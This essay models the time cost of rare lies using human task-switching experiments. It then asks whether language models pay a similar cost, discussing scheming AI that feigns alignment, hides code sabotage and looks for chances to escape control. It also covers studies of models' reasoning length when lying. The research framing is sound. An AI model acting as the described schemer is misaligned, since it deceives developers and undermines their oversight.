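A person who lies once in fifty answers loses more time on each lie than a person who lies half the time, but much less time overall. This follows from a simple model in which lies come at random and make up a share *p* of all answers. (In the earlier formula for the lie effect, *p* was the fraction of lies that are switches.) A lie takes *L* longer than a truth when neither is a switch, and every switch adds *s*, in either direction.

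A lie follows a truth with probability 1 − *p*, so the average lie takes *L* + (1 − *p*)*s* longer than a repeated truth. A truth follows a lie with probability *p*, so the average truth takes *ps* longer. Subtracting one from the other gives:

lie effect = *L* + *s*(1 − 2*p*)

When half the answers are lies, this is *L*. As lies become rare, it approaches *L* + *s*, so switching alone could produce a truth proportion effect.

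The lie effect understates what lying costs, because the switch back to honesty slows a truth and so makes the lies look faster by comparison. To find the full cost, compare the person with someone who answers every question truthfully. A share *p*(1 − *p*) of answers are switches into lying and an equal share are switches back, so:

overhead per answer = *pL* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*s*

overhead per lie = *L* + 2(1 − *p*)*s*

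The overhead per lie is always exactly *s* more than the lie effect. With invented values of *L* = 100 ms and *s* = 150 ms, the model gives the following times in milliseconds:

| Share of lies | Lie effect | Overhead per lie | Overhead per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 244 | 394 | 8 |
| 10% | 220 | 370 | 37 |
| 25% | 175 | 325 | 81 |
| 50% | 100 | 250 | 125 |
| 75% | 25 | 175 | 131 |

Over 1,000 answers, someone who lies 2% of the time tells 20 lies and loses about 8 seconds, while someone who lies half the time tells 500 and loses about two minutes. Switching accounts for three quarters of the rare liar's lost time, so practice that only speeds up the lie itself does not help much. Halving *L* would save 50 of the 394 ms lost per lie.

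The two switch costs need not be equal. Every switch into lying is eventually followed by a switch back to telling the truth, so the overhead depends only on the sum of the two costs.

Lies told in a row add less time each, because the whole run needs only one switch to lying and one back to telling the truth. In separate runs of *k* lies, each lie adds an average of *L* + 2*s*/*k*. With the same values, a single lie adds 400 ms, each lie in a run of five adds 160 ms, and each lie in a run of ten adds 130 ms.

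### The cost of being ready to lie

So far the model leaves out the mixing cost, *m*, which slows every answer while a person has to be ready for either task. For the person who lies 2% of the time, switching adds about 6 ms per answer. A mixing cost of 50 ms would be eight times as large, or 2,500 ms per lie. With these values, mixing adds more time than switching for anyone who lies in fewer than about 21% of answers. An ordinary lie test would not reveal the mixing cost, because *m* slows truthful and deceptive answers equally and so cancels out of the lie effect.

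Mixing costs appear even when switches are rare. *Beyond Feature Binding* cites several experiments in which people responded more slowly on repeat trials when a series contained only a few switches than when it contained none. De Jong interpreted this slowing as a compromise between limiting mental effort and performing adequately.

Whether *m* is larger than *s* varies between tasks. According to LaPlume et al. (2022), mixing costs tend to be larger than switch costs, and *The Random Soldier Kinematogram* found the same. But *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* found mixing costs of 220 to 490 ms and switch costs of 322 to 381 ms over four pairs of tasks, so neither was consistently larger.

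All these people knew that a switch could come at any moment. Someone guarding one secret through a long interview is in a similar position, so they may answer every question a little more slowly. Someone who tells an occasional unplanned white lie has no reason to keep a lie ready, so their mixing cost is probably close to zero. Long practice with neutral tasks removed the mixing cost, but a person who seldom lies gets little practice at mixing truth and lies.

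### Making everyone switch equally often

If switching alone caused the truth proportion effect, the lie effect should grow by the switch cost, *s*, when the share of lies falls from 75% to 25%. The training results in *Learning to Lie* would then imply that *s* is about 230 ms. In the first experiment in *When deception becomes easy*, Van Bockstaele and colleagues tested whether switching caused the effect.

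Participants answered 40 questions about themselves, such as whether they lived in the Netherlands. Runs of ten filler questions alternated with runs of ten scored questions. Frequent liars lied on all the filler questions, frequent truth-tellers answered them all truthfully, and controls lied on about half. In the scored runs, everyone alternated strictly between lies and truths, so the model predicts a lie effect of (*L* + *s*) − *s* = *L* for all three groups.

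| | Frequent liars | Controls | Frequent truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 1,499 ms | 1,520 ms | 1,389 ms |
| Truths | 1,411 ms | 1,426 ms | 1,332 ms |
| **Lie effect, response time** | **88 ms** | **95 ms** | **57 ms** |
| Errors on lies | 16.45% | 17.56% | 22.35% |
| Errors on truths | 14.91% | 13.66% | 15.12% |
| **Lie effect, percentage points of error** | **1.54** | **3.90** | **7.23** |

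The response times fit the prediction. The groups did not differ reliably, and the frequent truth-tellers, who should have had the largest lie effect if rarity mattered, had the smallest. Based on a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the published standard deviations, the frequent truth-tellers' lie effect is at most about 30 ms larger than that of the frequent liars. That is far below the 186 ms difference during training in the earlier study.

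The lie effect on errors does not fit the switching explanation, because it was larger among frequent truth-tellers than among frequent liars (*p* = 0.004) even though both groups switched equally often. Van Bockstaele and colleagues conclude that switching explains some of the truth proportion effect but probably not all of it.

The response times may make switching look more important than it is. Frequent truth-tellers answered faster than the other groups and made the most errors when they lied, so they may have answered too hastily. The analysis of response times excludes wrong answers. If they had taken more care, some of their errors might have become slow but correct lies, and their lie effect would have been larger.

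Strict alternation equalised switching, but it also gave the goal of lying little time to fade, because after the first two scored questions every participant had lied within the last two answers. If goal neglect normally contributes to the truth proportion effect, this design would have weakened that contribution as well.

The errors matter because a wrong answer on a lie trial is the truth, and for someone with a secret, accidentally telling the truth is much worse than answering 400 ms late. Frequent truth-tellers gave the true answer to more than a fifth of the questions they were supposed to answer falsely. Much of this was probably ordinary confusion or haste, since they also got 15% of the truths wrong.

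### Reminding people of the rare task

The idea of goal neglect comes from tasks in which people have to resist a habitual response. Van Bockstaele and colleagues describe an experiment by De Jong and others in which people named the ink colour of colour words. A conflicting word slowed people more when the pauses between trials were long, which gave attention time to lapse, than when they were short. Debey and colleagues similarly found a larger lie effect under conditions designed to make people neglect their goals.

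If a rare answer is slow because its goal has faded, a reminder should speed it up. In the second experiment, the word "LIE" or "TRUTH" appeared for one second before half the questions and correctly announced what to do. A plain cross appeared before the other half. The questions were about general knowledge, such as whether there is water in the sea, and frequent liars again lied 75% of the time, controls 50% and frequent truth-tellers 25%. Among the 68 students in the analysis, the average response times in milliseconds were:

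| | Frequent liars | Controls | Frequent truth-tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies without a cue | 1,607 | 1,705 | 1,578 |
| Truths without a cue | 1,590 | 1,508 | 1,267 |
| **Lie effect without a cue** | **16** | **197** | **311** |
| Lies with a cue | 1,598 | 1,587 | 1,399 |
| Truths with a cue | 1,432 | 1,426 | 1,272 |
| **Lie effect with a cue** | **166** | **161** | **126** |

(Some lie effects differ by 1 ms from the averages above them because of rounding.)

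The truth proportion effect was large without a cue, but the groups no longer differed with one. The cue mainly sped up the rare answers, by 158 ms for the truths of frequent liars and 179 ms for the lies of frequent truth-tellers. The common answers changed by less than 10 ms in both groups. Error rates showed the same pattern, but the effect of the cue on the group difference in errors was not significant.

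Van Bockstaele and colleagues interpret this as evidence of goal neglect, but they accept that the cue may also have reduced switch costs. It gave people a second to prepare, and plain words such as "LIE" usually make switching easier than arbitrary symbols do. Rare answers are mostly switches, so preparation would also help them most.

Under the switching model, the results without a cue would require an *s* of about 295 ms, and the results with a cue would put it near zero. A rough confidence interval for the cued results still includes an *s* of about 80 ms, so those results don't show that a second of preparation eliminates the switch cost.

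The common answers provide weak evidence for goal neglect. If the order was random, three quarters of the rare answers and one quarter of the common ones were switches. A cue that only made switching easier should then have sped up the common answers about a third as much as the rare ones, or by 50 to 60 ms, but their response times hardly changed. However, each group had only 21 to 24 people, so a 50 ms difference could easily be noise.

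Van Bockstaele and colleagues favour goal neglect mainly because the errors in their first experiment still differed when switching was equal. They suggest repeating the second experiment with a reminder that does not reveal the next task, such as the general words "fast" or "quick", which another team had used. If such a word also removed the group difference, preparation for a particular task could not be the reason.

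### Other effects of rarity

Memory for particular questions may also have contributed to the second experiment's results, because the filler and scored trials used the same questions. Frequent liars had to lie on each question six times out of eight, so they could often predict the required answer from the question alone. Van Bockstaele and colleagues accept that the findings might not hold for new questions. This objection does not apply to their first experiment, where the scored questions were separate from the fillers and required lies and truths equally often in every group.

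They suggest that people may also change their strategy. People can follow their first impulse if it is usually right, but have to slow down and think if it is usually wrong. The frequent truth-tellers' fast, error-prone answers in the first experiment fit this fairly well.

Rare responses can be slow even when nobody is lying. In *The Reaction Switching Produces A Greater Bias to Prepotent Response*, people responded to one common signal and to a rarer signal that required a different response. When they got the rare signal wrong, they tended to give the common response. People who slowed more on rare signals also made more errors on them.

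To separate rarity from switching, Van Bockstaele and colleagues propose comparing two sequences of six answers. Both contain two lies and four truths and end with a scored truth followed by a scored lie. The scored lie follows four truths in a row in one sequence and only two in the other. Both scored lies are switches, so switching alone could not explain a larger lie effect after four truths. Goal neglect could still explain it, since the goal of lying has had longer to fade.

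For someone who rarely lies, goal neglect and the rarity of lies would both make *L* larger than a balanced test suggests. If *L* doubled to 200 ms when 2% of answers were lies, the overhead would rise from 394 to 494 ms per lie, but only from 8 to 10 ms when averaged over all answers.

### Whether rare switches cost more

The model also assumes that *s* stays the same however often a person switches, but results from neutral tasks suggest that it changes. *Dissociating Expectancy-Based and Experience-Based Control in Task Switching* reports that Monsell and Mizon had separate groups switch on 25, 50 or 75% of trials and found smaller switch costs in groups that switched more often. *The effect of performing versus preparing a task* reports a switch cost of 130 ms in an experiment where switching was less likely, compared with 44 and 53 ms in two earlier experiments. The researchers suggest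 that the lower chance of a switch may explain the difference, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

Strivens, Koch and Lavric (2024), in *Exploring “phasic” vs. “tonic” accounts of the effect of switch probability*, looked at where the difference comes from. Participants heard a man and a woman say numbers at the same time and judged whether the number spoken by one of them was above or below five. A picture showed which voice to listen to. The voice changed on 25% of trials in one session and on 75% in another, and participants knew these percentages. When the picture appeared 100 ms after the previous response, the average response times in milliseconds were:

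| | Switch | Repeat | Switch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (48 people), 25% switches | 1,171 | 939 | 232 |
| First experiment, 75% switches | 1,149 | 1,015 | 134 |
| Second experiment (64 people), 25% switches | 1,188 | 943 | 245 |
| Second experiment, 75% switches | 1,160 | 1,016 | 144 |

The switch cost was about 100 ms larger when switches were rare, but the switch trials were not significantly slower. Most of the difference came from the repeat trials, which were faster when people seldom had to switch. A rare liar might therefore have a large switch cost without lying more slowly than someone who switches often, because their honest answers would be faster.

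An answer that requires a switch takes *m* + *s* longer than an answer from a person who never lies. If people who seldom switch have a larger *s* because their repeats are faster, their *m* is smaller by a similar amount. Adding the mixing cost (*m*) of frequent switchers to the switch cost (*s*) of rare switchers would therefore count some of the delay twice, so both estimates should come from people with similar habits.

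One explanation is that people who expect a switch begin preparing for it before they see the cue. Strivens and colleagues tested this by extending the time before the picture appeared from 100 to 2,200 ms. If this were right, the extra time should have strengthened the effect of switch frequency, but it did not. They think it more likely that people adopt a lasting setting, which favours either staying on one task or being able to switch, or that they learn to respond differently to the cues.

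Rarity had a less consistent effect on errors. In the second experiment, people made more errors on rare switches than on common ones (6.4% versus 5.3% after the short interval, and 5.8% versus 4.0% after the long one). There was no such increase on switch trials in the first experiment. Switching between voices is also very different from switching between truth and lies, since the participants only changed whom they listened to and kept the same rule for responding.

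In a random sequence where about 15% of answers are lies, 25% of answers are switches. If only 2% are lies, about 4% of answers are switches, which is well below the range tested in these experiments. The switch cost might keep growing as switches become rarer, or it might level off. Even if it doubled to 300 ms, the overhead would average 688 ms per lie, or 14 ms per answer.

The switch cost also depends on how recently the task last changed. In the first two experiments by Mendl and colleagues, it was 134 and 115 ms after a pair in which the task repeated, but 88 and 30 ms after a pair in which it changed. Someone who lies rarely nearly always switches to lying after a long run of truths, then switches back immediately. If the same effect occurs with truth and lies, the switch to lying would have a larger cost than the switch back. The total might then be close to the model's 2*s*, but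 a test that measured only the cost of switching to the lie would miss the smaller cost of switching back.

### Ways to make a rare lie cheaper

Preparation seems the most useful. Meiran (1996), in *Reconfiguration of Processing Mode Prior to Task Performance*, showed with neutral tasks that the switch cost is smaller when the cue comes well before the task. Preparation also appears to help more when switches are rare. In *Does preparation help to switch auditory attention between simultaneous voices*, it sharply reduced the switch cost when 25% of trials were switches, but did not significantly reduce the smaller cost when 75% were. A person who sees the dangerous question coming can therefore make much of the switch before anyone is waiting for an answer. Trying to stay prepared all the time may instead add a mixing cost to every honest answer.

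Memorising a lie should mainly reduce *L*. If *L* fell to zero and the switch cost stayed at 150 ms, a rare liar would still need an extra 294 ms per lie. The word-and-colour experiments suggest that memorising an answer well might also reduce the switch cost, but memorising helps only if the liar has guessed the question correctly.

Telling lies in runs spreads the two switches over several lies. Some lie tests already work this way. In *Does the inferior frontal sulcus play a functional role in deception?*, the colour that signalled whether to lie changed only after every six statements. With the invented values, each lie in a run of six adds 150 ms, compared with 250 ms in a random sequence with the same share of lies. In an interview, though, the interviewer chooses the questions, so a suspect can hardly group the awkward ones together. An interviewer who knew about switch costs would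 keep them apart.

A liar could also try to avoid switching by following one rule for both kinds of answer, such as "say what fits my story". An honest answer about the weather and a false one about the money would then belong to the same task, but the liar would have to check every answer against the story, including the harmless ones. If this check replaced both *L* and *s*, it would have to take less than 125 ms per answer to save time for a person who lies half the time, and less than 8 ms for a person who lies 2% of the time. In terms of time, a single rule therefore suits frequent liars much better than rare ones.

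### Surrounding critical questions with truthful ones

Van Bockstaele and colleagues propose using the truth proportion effect to detect lies. An examiner would mostly ask questions whose answers can be checked, which a guilty suspect would have to answer truthfully. A few incriminating questions would be mixed in. To make lying as hard as possible, they recommend many switches between truth and lies and conditions that encourage goal neglect.

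These aims conflict to some extent. The suspect can't switch often without lying often, and each lie refreshes the goal that the examiner wants the suspect to neglect. If there are few lies, the examiner can at best space them out so that each one requires its own switch.

Making lies rarer also leaves fewer lies to measure. If single response times vary equally for lies and truths, the uncertainty of the lie effect in a test of fixed length is proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of lies. With the invented values, reducing this share from 50% to 25% makes the lie effect 75% larger and the uncertainty only 15% larger. At 2%, the lie effect is 2.4 times as large as in a balanced test, but the uncertainty is 3.6 times as large, so the balanced test is better. The best share under these assumptions is about 22%.

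The measured benefit for response times was modest. Without cues, the average lie effect in the second experiment rose from 197 ms in the control group to 311 ms among frequent truth-tellers. It also varied more between people, so the ratio of the effect to its standard deviation rose only from 1.28 to 1.50. If individual lie effects followed a bell curve, about 90% of controls and 93% of frequent truth-tellers would be slower when lying. For errors, the same ratio rose from 0.39 to 0.99, so an examiner might gain more by counting accidental truths than by timing the answers. That would only work if suspects also told the truth by accident when no experimenter was telling them to lie.

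Neither experiment included people who answered the critical questions honestly. An innocent suspect doesn't need to switch to lying, but may still be slow to answer a rare and alarming question about a crime. Surrounding that question with harmless ones could make it stand out more and increase the delay. Researchers would need to ask liars and honest people the same mixture of questions to find out whether the method can tell them apart.

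Rehearsal is another problem, since a guilty suspect can predict many of the incriminating questions. Van Bockstaele and colleagues expect practised liars to show little or no lie effect, which would make the test inconclusive. They mention unexpected questions as a way to increase mental load, because a suspect is unlikely to have a lie ready for them. Such questions would also prevent much of the preparation that makes a rare switch easier.

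Outside simple laboratory tests, it is uncertain whether lying slows answers or speeds them up. In *Jumping the gun*, a security officer in a realistic virtual airport asked people yes/no questions about their belongings. Liars responded more quickly to the questions they lied about than to those they answered truthfully, while people who had nothing to lie about answered all the questions equally quickly. The researchers suggest this may be an unconscious reaction to having to lie. Preparation could also explain it, because people who know what they have to hide can have "no" ready before the officer finishes speaking.

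## Whether language models pay a similar cost

Some AI safety researchers worry about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training only because doing so will help them gain power later. One argument against expecting schemers is that scheming would require extra reasoning, which training might select against. This resembles the finding that people take longer to lie than to tell the truth. It raises the question of whether language models also perform worse when they switch between truthful and deceptive answers, and whether that would matter for a system that seldom deceives anyone.

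### The speed argument

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a schemer has to work out that doing well in training will serve its long-term goal. It then has to keep looking for chances to escape human control, some of which may be traps set by its developers. If it also works against them in the meantime, for example by hiding weaknesses in the code it writes, it has to avoid getting caught and keep its cover stories consistent.

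Carlsmith thinks a capable system could probably notice easily that scheming would benefit it. Recognising a real opportunity seems harder to him, at least for systems only somewhat more capable than people and under close monitoring. Early sabotage seems harder still, but a schemer doesn't have to attempt it.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a model would use to decide to play along. If a network can perform about 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input, and the decision takes ten of them, it uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into the task. Scheming may also have an advantage, because many long-term goals lead to it and training could settle on one that is simple to represent. Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. He concludes that the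 extra reasoning probably matters more than the simpler goal.

Carlsmith calls this calculation hazy, and it depends on the system repeating the decision for every input. A system that stored the conclusion would avoid most of that repetition, though it might still have to check repeatedly for opportunities. Both differences could also be too small for training to respond to. Carlsmith does not treat the argument as decisive, and puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than humans and trained with standard methods.

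### What a switch cost would add

In the model of rare lying, switching adds 2*p*(1 − *p*)*s* to the computation used for the average answer. If a schemer deceives in one answer out of 10,000 and each switch uses a tenth as much computation as an ordinary answer (both numbers are invented), switching adds 0.002% to the total. That is one fiftieth of Carlsmith's figure of 0.1%. For switching to add 0.1%, each switch would have to use as much computation as five ordinary answers.

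The check for opportunities is more like a mixing cost, since the system has to check even when it ends up behaving honestly. For a system that rarely deceives, this could be nearly all of the overhead. A schemer that avoids early sabotage would mostly give the same answers as an honest system until its opportunity came, so it would rarely switch. Evidence that readiness to deceive makes ordinary answers worse would therefore support the speed argument much more than evidence of a lasting switch cost would.

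### Reasoning tokens in truthful and false answers

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The length of this reasoning, counted in short units of text called tokens, is a rough counterpart of human response time. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, counted these tokens while three models answered 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The researchers instructed each model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who speaks without regard to whether a statement is true. The analysis included 11 to 20 rounds of the full set per model.

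| | Gemma-4-e4b | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen-3.5-9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers under the instruction to lie | 96.3% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Tokens for truthful answers, compared with lies | 10.3% fewer | 50.9% fewer | 68.0% fewer |
| Tokens for truthful answers, compared with indifferent ones | 9.4% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 75.3% fewer |

GPT-OSS used about twice as many tokens for lies as for truths, and Qwen about three times as many. The Gemma figures understate the difference because they exclude answers with no reasoning, which made up 28.4% of Gemma's answers when it was instructed to tell the truth but only 5.8% when it was instructed to lie.

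It is less clear why the models used the extra tokens. Morales and colleagues had expected indifferent answers to need the fewest, since a speaker who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out. But in two models these answers used about as many tokens as lies did, and in Qwen they used 29% more. Finding the truth and then rejecting it therefore can't easily explain the whole pattern.

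The reasoning texts suggest other explanations. In some, a model works out what its role requires, compares the three false options, or considers whether the instruction is a test of its honesty. These are only examples, because the researchers did not systematically analyse the texts. The indifferent role also conflicted with a separate instruction to think carefully.

The experiment measured a lie effect but did not test for a switch cost. The researchers reset the model's memory between questions, so each answer was the first in its conversation. Neither switching nor mixing can therefore have inflated the lie effect, but the experiment cannot show whether a false answer would need more tokens after a truthful one than after another false one.

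All three models were open-weight, two were small, and all lied on instruction. Morales and colleagues also cite an analysis by Taylor and Bergen in which four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, reasoned at greater length when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to deceive. That makes the result somewhat more relevant to scheming, although a group average is still far from enough to identify a single lie.

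Token counts also may not reflect computation inside the network. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model without a separate reasoning stage. Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's answer. When the model was prompted to lie, candidate false answers appeared in its intermediate layers at these tokens, before it began its answer. Disabling parts of the early and middle layers at these tokens made the model worse at lying and often led it to tell the truth. Truthful answers did not depend on the formatting tokens in the same way.

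A false answer can therefore require different processing without requiring more tokens or noticeably more time. The network processes the formatting tokens whether or not it is about to lie. If lying uses capacity that would otherwise help with the task, the model's answers might get worse. Carlsmith's calculation is about this kind of loss, but Huan and colleagues did not show that lying takes more total computation.

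### Why an unstable answer is different from a slow one

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) studied when models recommend deception. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost them a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The model chose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning for a set number of sentences. Reasoning made honest recommendations more likely, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect.

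The researchers then reworded the dilemmas, generated new answers to the same dilemma, or added random noise to the model's internal activity. All three changes reversed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. The researchers suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller regions in the space of the model's internal states, so a small change is more likely to move the model out of them.

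Part of this asymmetry would arise simply because most answers were honest. Suppose 80 of every 100 answers are honest, and someone generates pairs of answers to the same dilemmas. Changes from deceptive to honest will be about as common as changes in the other direction, because the order within a pair is arbitrary. But there are only a quarter as many deceptive answers, so each is four times as likely to flip. Models in this study favoured honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered immediately, so the flip rate for deceptive answers needs to be more than about four times the rate for honest ones before the difference is much evidence about the shape of the internal space.

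Other results are harder to explain this way. The researchers checked which answer a model would give after each sentence of its reasoning, using equal numbers of cases that ended in honesty and in deception. Stretches that favoured deception were shorter than stretches that favoured honesty, even when the model finally chose deception.

Instability is a separate problem from extra time. A model could lie in very few tokens but answer honestly if somebody reworded the question, or it could need many tokens to lie but tell the same lie every time. For a schemer, instability would mean accidentally telling the truth, which is closer to the errors that frequent truth-tellers made on lie trials than to their slow responses. Flip rates don't show whether switching contributes to the instability, because no dilemma followed a deliberately varied sequence of honest and deceptive answers.

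### Changing tasks within a conversation

Research on other tasks gives some idea of how switching affects language models. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested 15 task switches within conversations and found that many of them significantly reduced performance.

Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, define a switch cost more explicitly. They gave models one, three or five solved examples and then a new problem, which came either from the same task or from another one. The switch cost is the percentage change in the score:

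switch cost = 100 × (score after another task − score after the same task) / score after the same task

A negative value means worse performance after a switch. The cost was much larger for switches from text to images than for switches from images to text:

| | Text to image, 1 example | Text to image, 5 examples | Image to text, 1 example | Image to text, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.7% | −35.5% | +0.9% | −4.5% |
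| Gemma-3n | −18.9% | −42.7% | −2.1% | −7.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | −19.8% | −29.0% | +0.9% | −0.8% |
| Pixtral | −12.9% | −19.0% | +0.6% | −3.2% |

These numbers are ambiguous in the same way as human switch costs, which might equally be benefits of repetition. Solved examples of the same task show a model what kind of answer to give, and five do this better than one. The measured cost could therefore grow with the number of examples because the same-task baseline improves, even if the earlier task does no additional harm. Gupta and colleagues instead used performance without any earlier conversation as the baseline. A good experiment would use both baselines.

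Models may also carry over material that is no longer relevant. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models to identify when the topic changed and which earlier turns were still relevant. No earlier turns were relevant after a change, but in one set of conversations Llama 3.1 8B listed some at 88% of the changes, while GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 did so at less than 1%. In another set, o3 did so at 31%. Some models correctly announced a new topic and still listed old turns as relevant. The test directly measures which turns models select, but it does not show how much selecting old turns would have worsened their answers.

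If nobody announces the change, a model also has to detect it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that the models it tested adapted poorly to hidden rule changes in a text version of a card-sorting test. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave models several groups of equivalent software tools and changed which group worked without warning. After the working group changed to one that had never worked before, only a quarter of GPT-5.5's tool calls went to the right group. The model still completed 87% of the turns because it usually called several groups at once.

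GPT-5.5 thus avoided much of the damage from a change by doing extra work on ordinary turns, which again looks more like a mixing cost than a switch cost. When Ye told the models to reuse whatever had just worked and to change after a failure, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved a lot, but two others improved only slightly. Much of the difficulty may therefore have been in choosing a strategy. With a cue such as "lie now", a model would not have to discover the change, so the size of a cued switch cost can't be predicted from these results.

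### What carries over in people and in models

In people, the previous task can stay active for a while and interfere with the next one. Carry-over works differently in a language model. Its parameters stay fixed while it answers, and Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that its state then depends only on the tokens it has processed so far. Two copies with the same parameters and the same preceding text are in the same state, even if one has waited an hour.

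An earlier lie can therefore affect a later answer only through text that is still in the model's context, the material it processes when it generates the next token. Removing that text eliminates the carry-over. A pause gives a person time for the old task to fade, but it has no effect on a model, which would need to process or generate more tokens to prepare for a switch.

A scheming model might deceive in one conversation out of thousands, and each conversation could begin with an empty context. Its first deceptive answer would then follow no earlier answer, so there would be no switch cost in the usual sense. The model might still have to depart from an honest habit learned in training, but this would add to the cost of lying itself rather than the cost of switching. Honest answers in other conversations would make no difference unless the system stored notes about them or further training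 changed its parameters.

Practice also works differently in models. People learn from each trial, whereas a model with fixed parameters can adapt only to examples in its context and loses that adaptation when the context is gone. Additional training is closer to a person's long practice, although the learning methods differ.

Finding a switch cost in language models, as in people, would not show that the two have the same cause. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, none of which measured task switching. One was the Stroop task, which involves naming the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. Conflict between word and colour lowered accuracy in both groups, but far more in the models (from 92.6% to 55.5%) than in people (from 97.6% to 92.5%).

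### An experiment that would measure the switch cost

An experimenter could mix instructions to tell the truth and to lie within one conversation, in random order and equal number, which would give the same four kinds of trial as in people. Besides reasoning tokens, the experimenter should record errors and the model's probability for each possible answer, because a model without a reasoning stage could have a switch cost that token counts do not show.

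Language models allow a comparison that is impossible with people. The experimenter can copy a conversation and change only the last exchange before the critical question, so that its answer is truthful in one copy and false in the other. If the critical question requires a lie, the difference between the copies is the cost of switching to lying. Writing the earlier answers in advance would keep the model's own mistakes from spoiling the comparison.

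Token counts vary widely, so the experimenter should probably analyse ratios as well as differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lie takes 400 tokens after a lie and 440 after a truth, while a truth takes 200 after a truth and 220 after a lie. Switching adds 40 tokens to the lie and 20 to the truth, which is a 10% increase in both cases. Whether the switch costs count as equal depends on the scale, so the experimenter should choose a scale before seeing the data.

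Several controls would be necessary:

- Two different cues for each instruction would separate a change of task from a change of cue.
- A version that asks for the opposite of the right answer, openly and without a liar's role, would show how much of the cost comes from negation.
- Conversations with only truths or only lies would give the mixing cost. They would need to have the same length as the mixed ones, with each question complete in itself. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports an average drop of 39% when the details of a single task arrive over several turns, which is a loss that has nothing to do with switching tasks.
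- The experimenter would also have to keep earlier reasoning tokens in the context or remove them consistently, because they are another route for carry-over.

To study the effect of practice, the experimenter would take all these measurements before and after additional training. One copy of the model would train on conversations that mix truths and lies, and another on the same number of truths and lies in separate conversations. If only the first copy had a smaller switch cost afterwards, practice at switching would be the likely reason. The final test should use new questions, since a model can memorise answers too. The experimenter could also train further copies with and without a penalty for long reasoning, to test whether the switch cost falls only when training rewards reducing it.

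Even if such an experiment found a switching cost that persisted after practice, it would have tested only lies told on instruction. A scheming model might deceive because of a goal it formed in training, and deciding when to deceive could take far more reasoning than switching between two instructions.

### When a cost would count against deception

Extra reasoning does not by itself make training remove deception. Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. A simple reward with a penalty for length is:

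reward = task score − penalty per token × number of tokens

If the penalty is zero, extra tokens have no direct effect on the reward, though they could still matter indirectly, for example by using up a limited token budget. If there is a penalty, it disfavours deception only when the average loss from extra tokens exceeds any average gain in task score from deception.

If a model rarely deceives, deception adds very few tokens to its average answer. As a hypothetical example, if deceiving took 200 extra tokens and happened in one answer out of 10,000, it would add an average of 0.02 tokens per answer. A check for opportunities to deceive that used 10 tokens on every answer would add 500 times as much. Training could respond to either increase only if it stood out from the ordinary variation in the length of reasoning, and deception that happened only after training would provide no training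 signal.

A LessWrong post, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, replies to Carlsmith that speed costs probably do not matter for models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its author proposes a test in which a model starts its reasoning with a short passage of scheming and then goes through a similar amount of reinforcement learning. The author predicts with 75% probability that the scheming would survive, even with a mild penalty for length. The author also lowered their overall estimate of the chance of scheming in the first AI systems able to make safety research ten times faster, from about 25% to 15%, but for other reasons, such as the influence of human-written text on how models reason.

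Comments on the post offer some evidence that training can leave computationally demanding reasoning in place. One commenter describes an OpenAI model that reasoned at length about how its developers would reward it, and says that this awareness of its situation increased during reinforcement learning. The author objects that the examples came from test environments that encouraged such behaviour. Reasoning about rewards is also not the same as scheming, though it would be one of the parts of scheming that require more computation.

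Under a strong penalty, reinforcement learning could shorten the reasoning before a lie without changing the lie or making deception rarer, much as practice makes people faster at lying without making them more honest. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure or limiting their computation, but notes that this could make them less capable. It could also make them less honest, since the models that Yuan and colleagues tested became more likely to recommend the honest option when they reasoned for longer.
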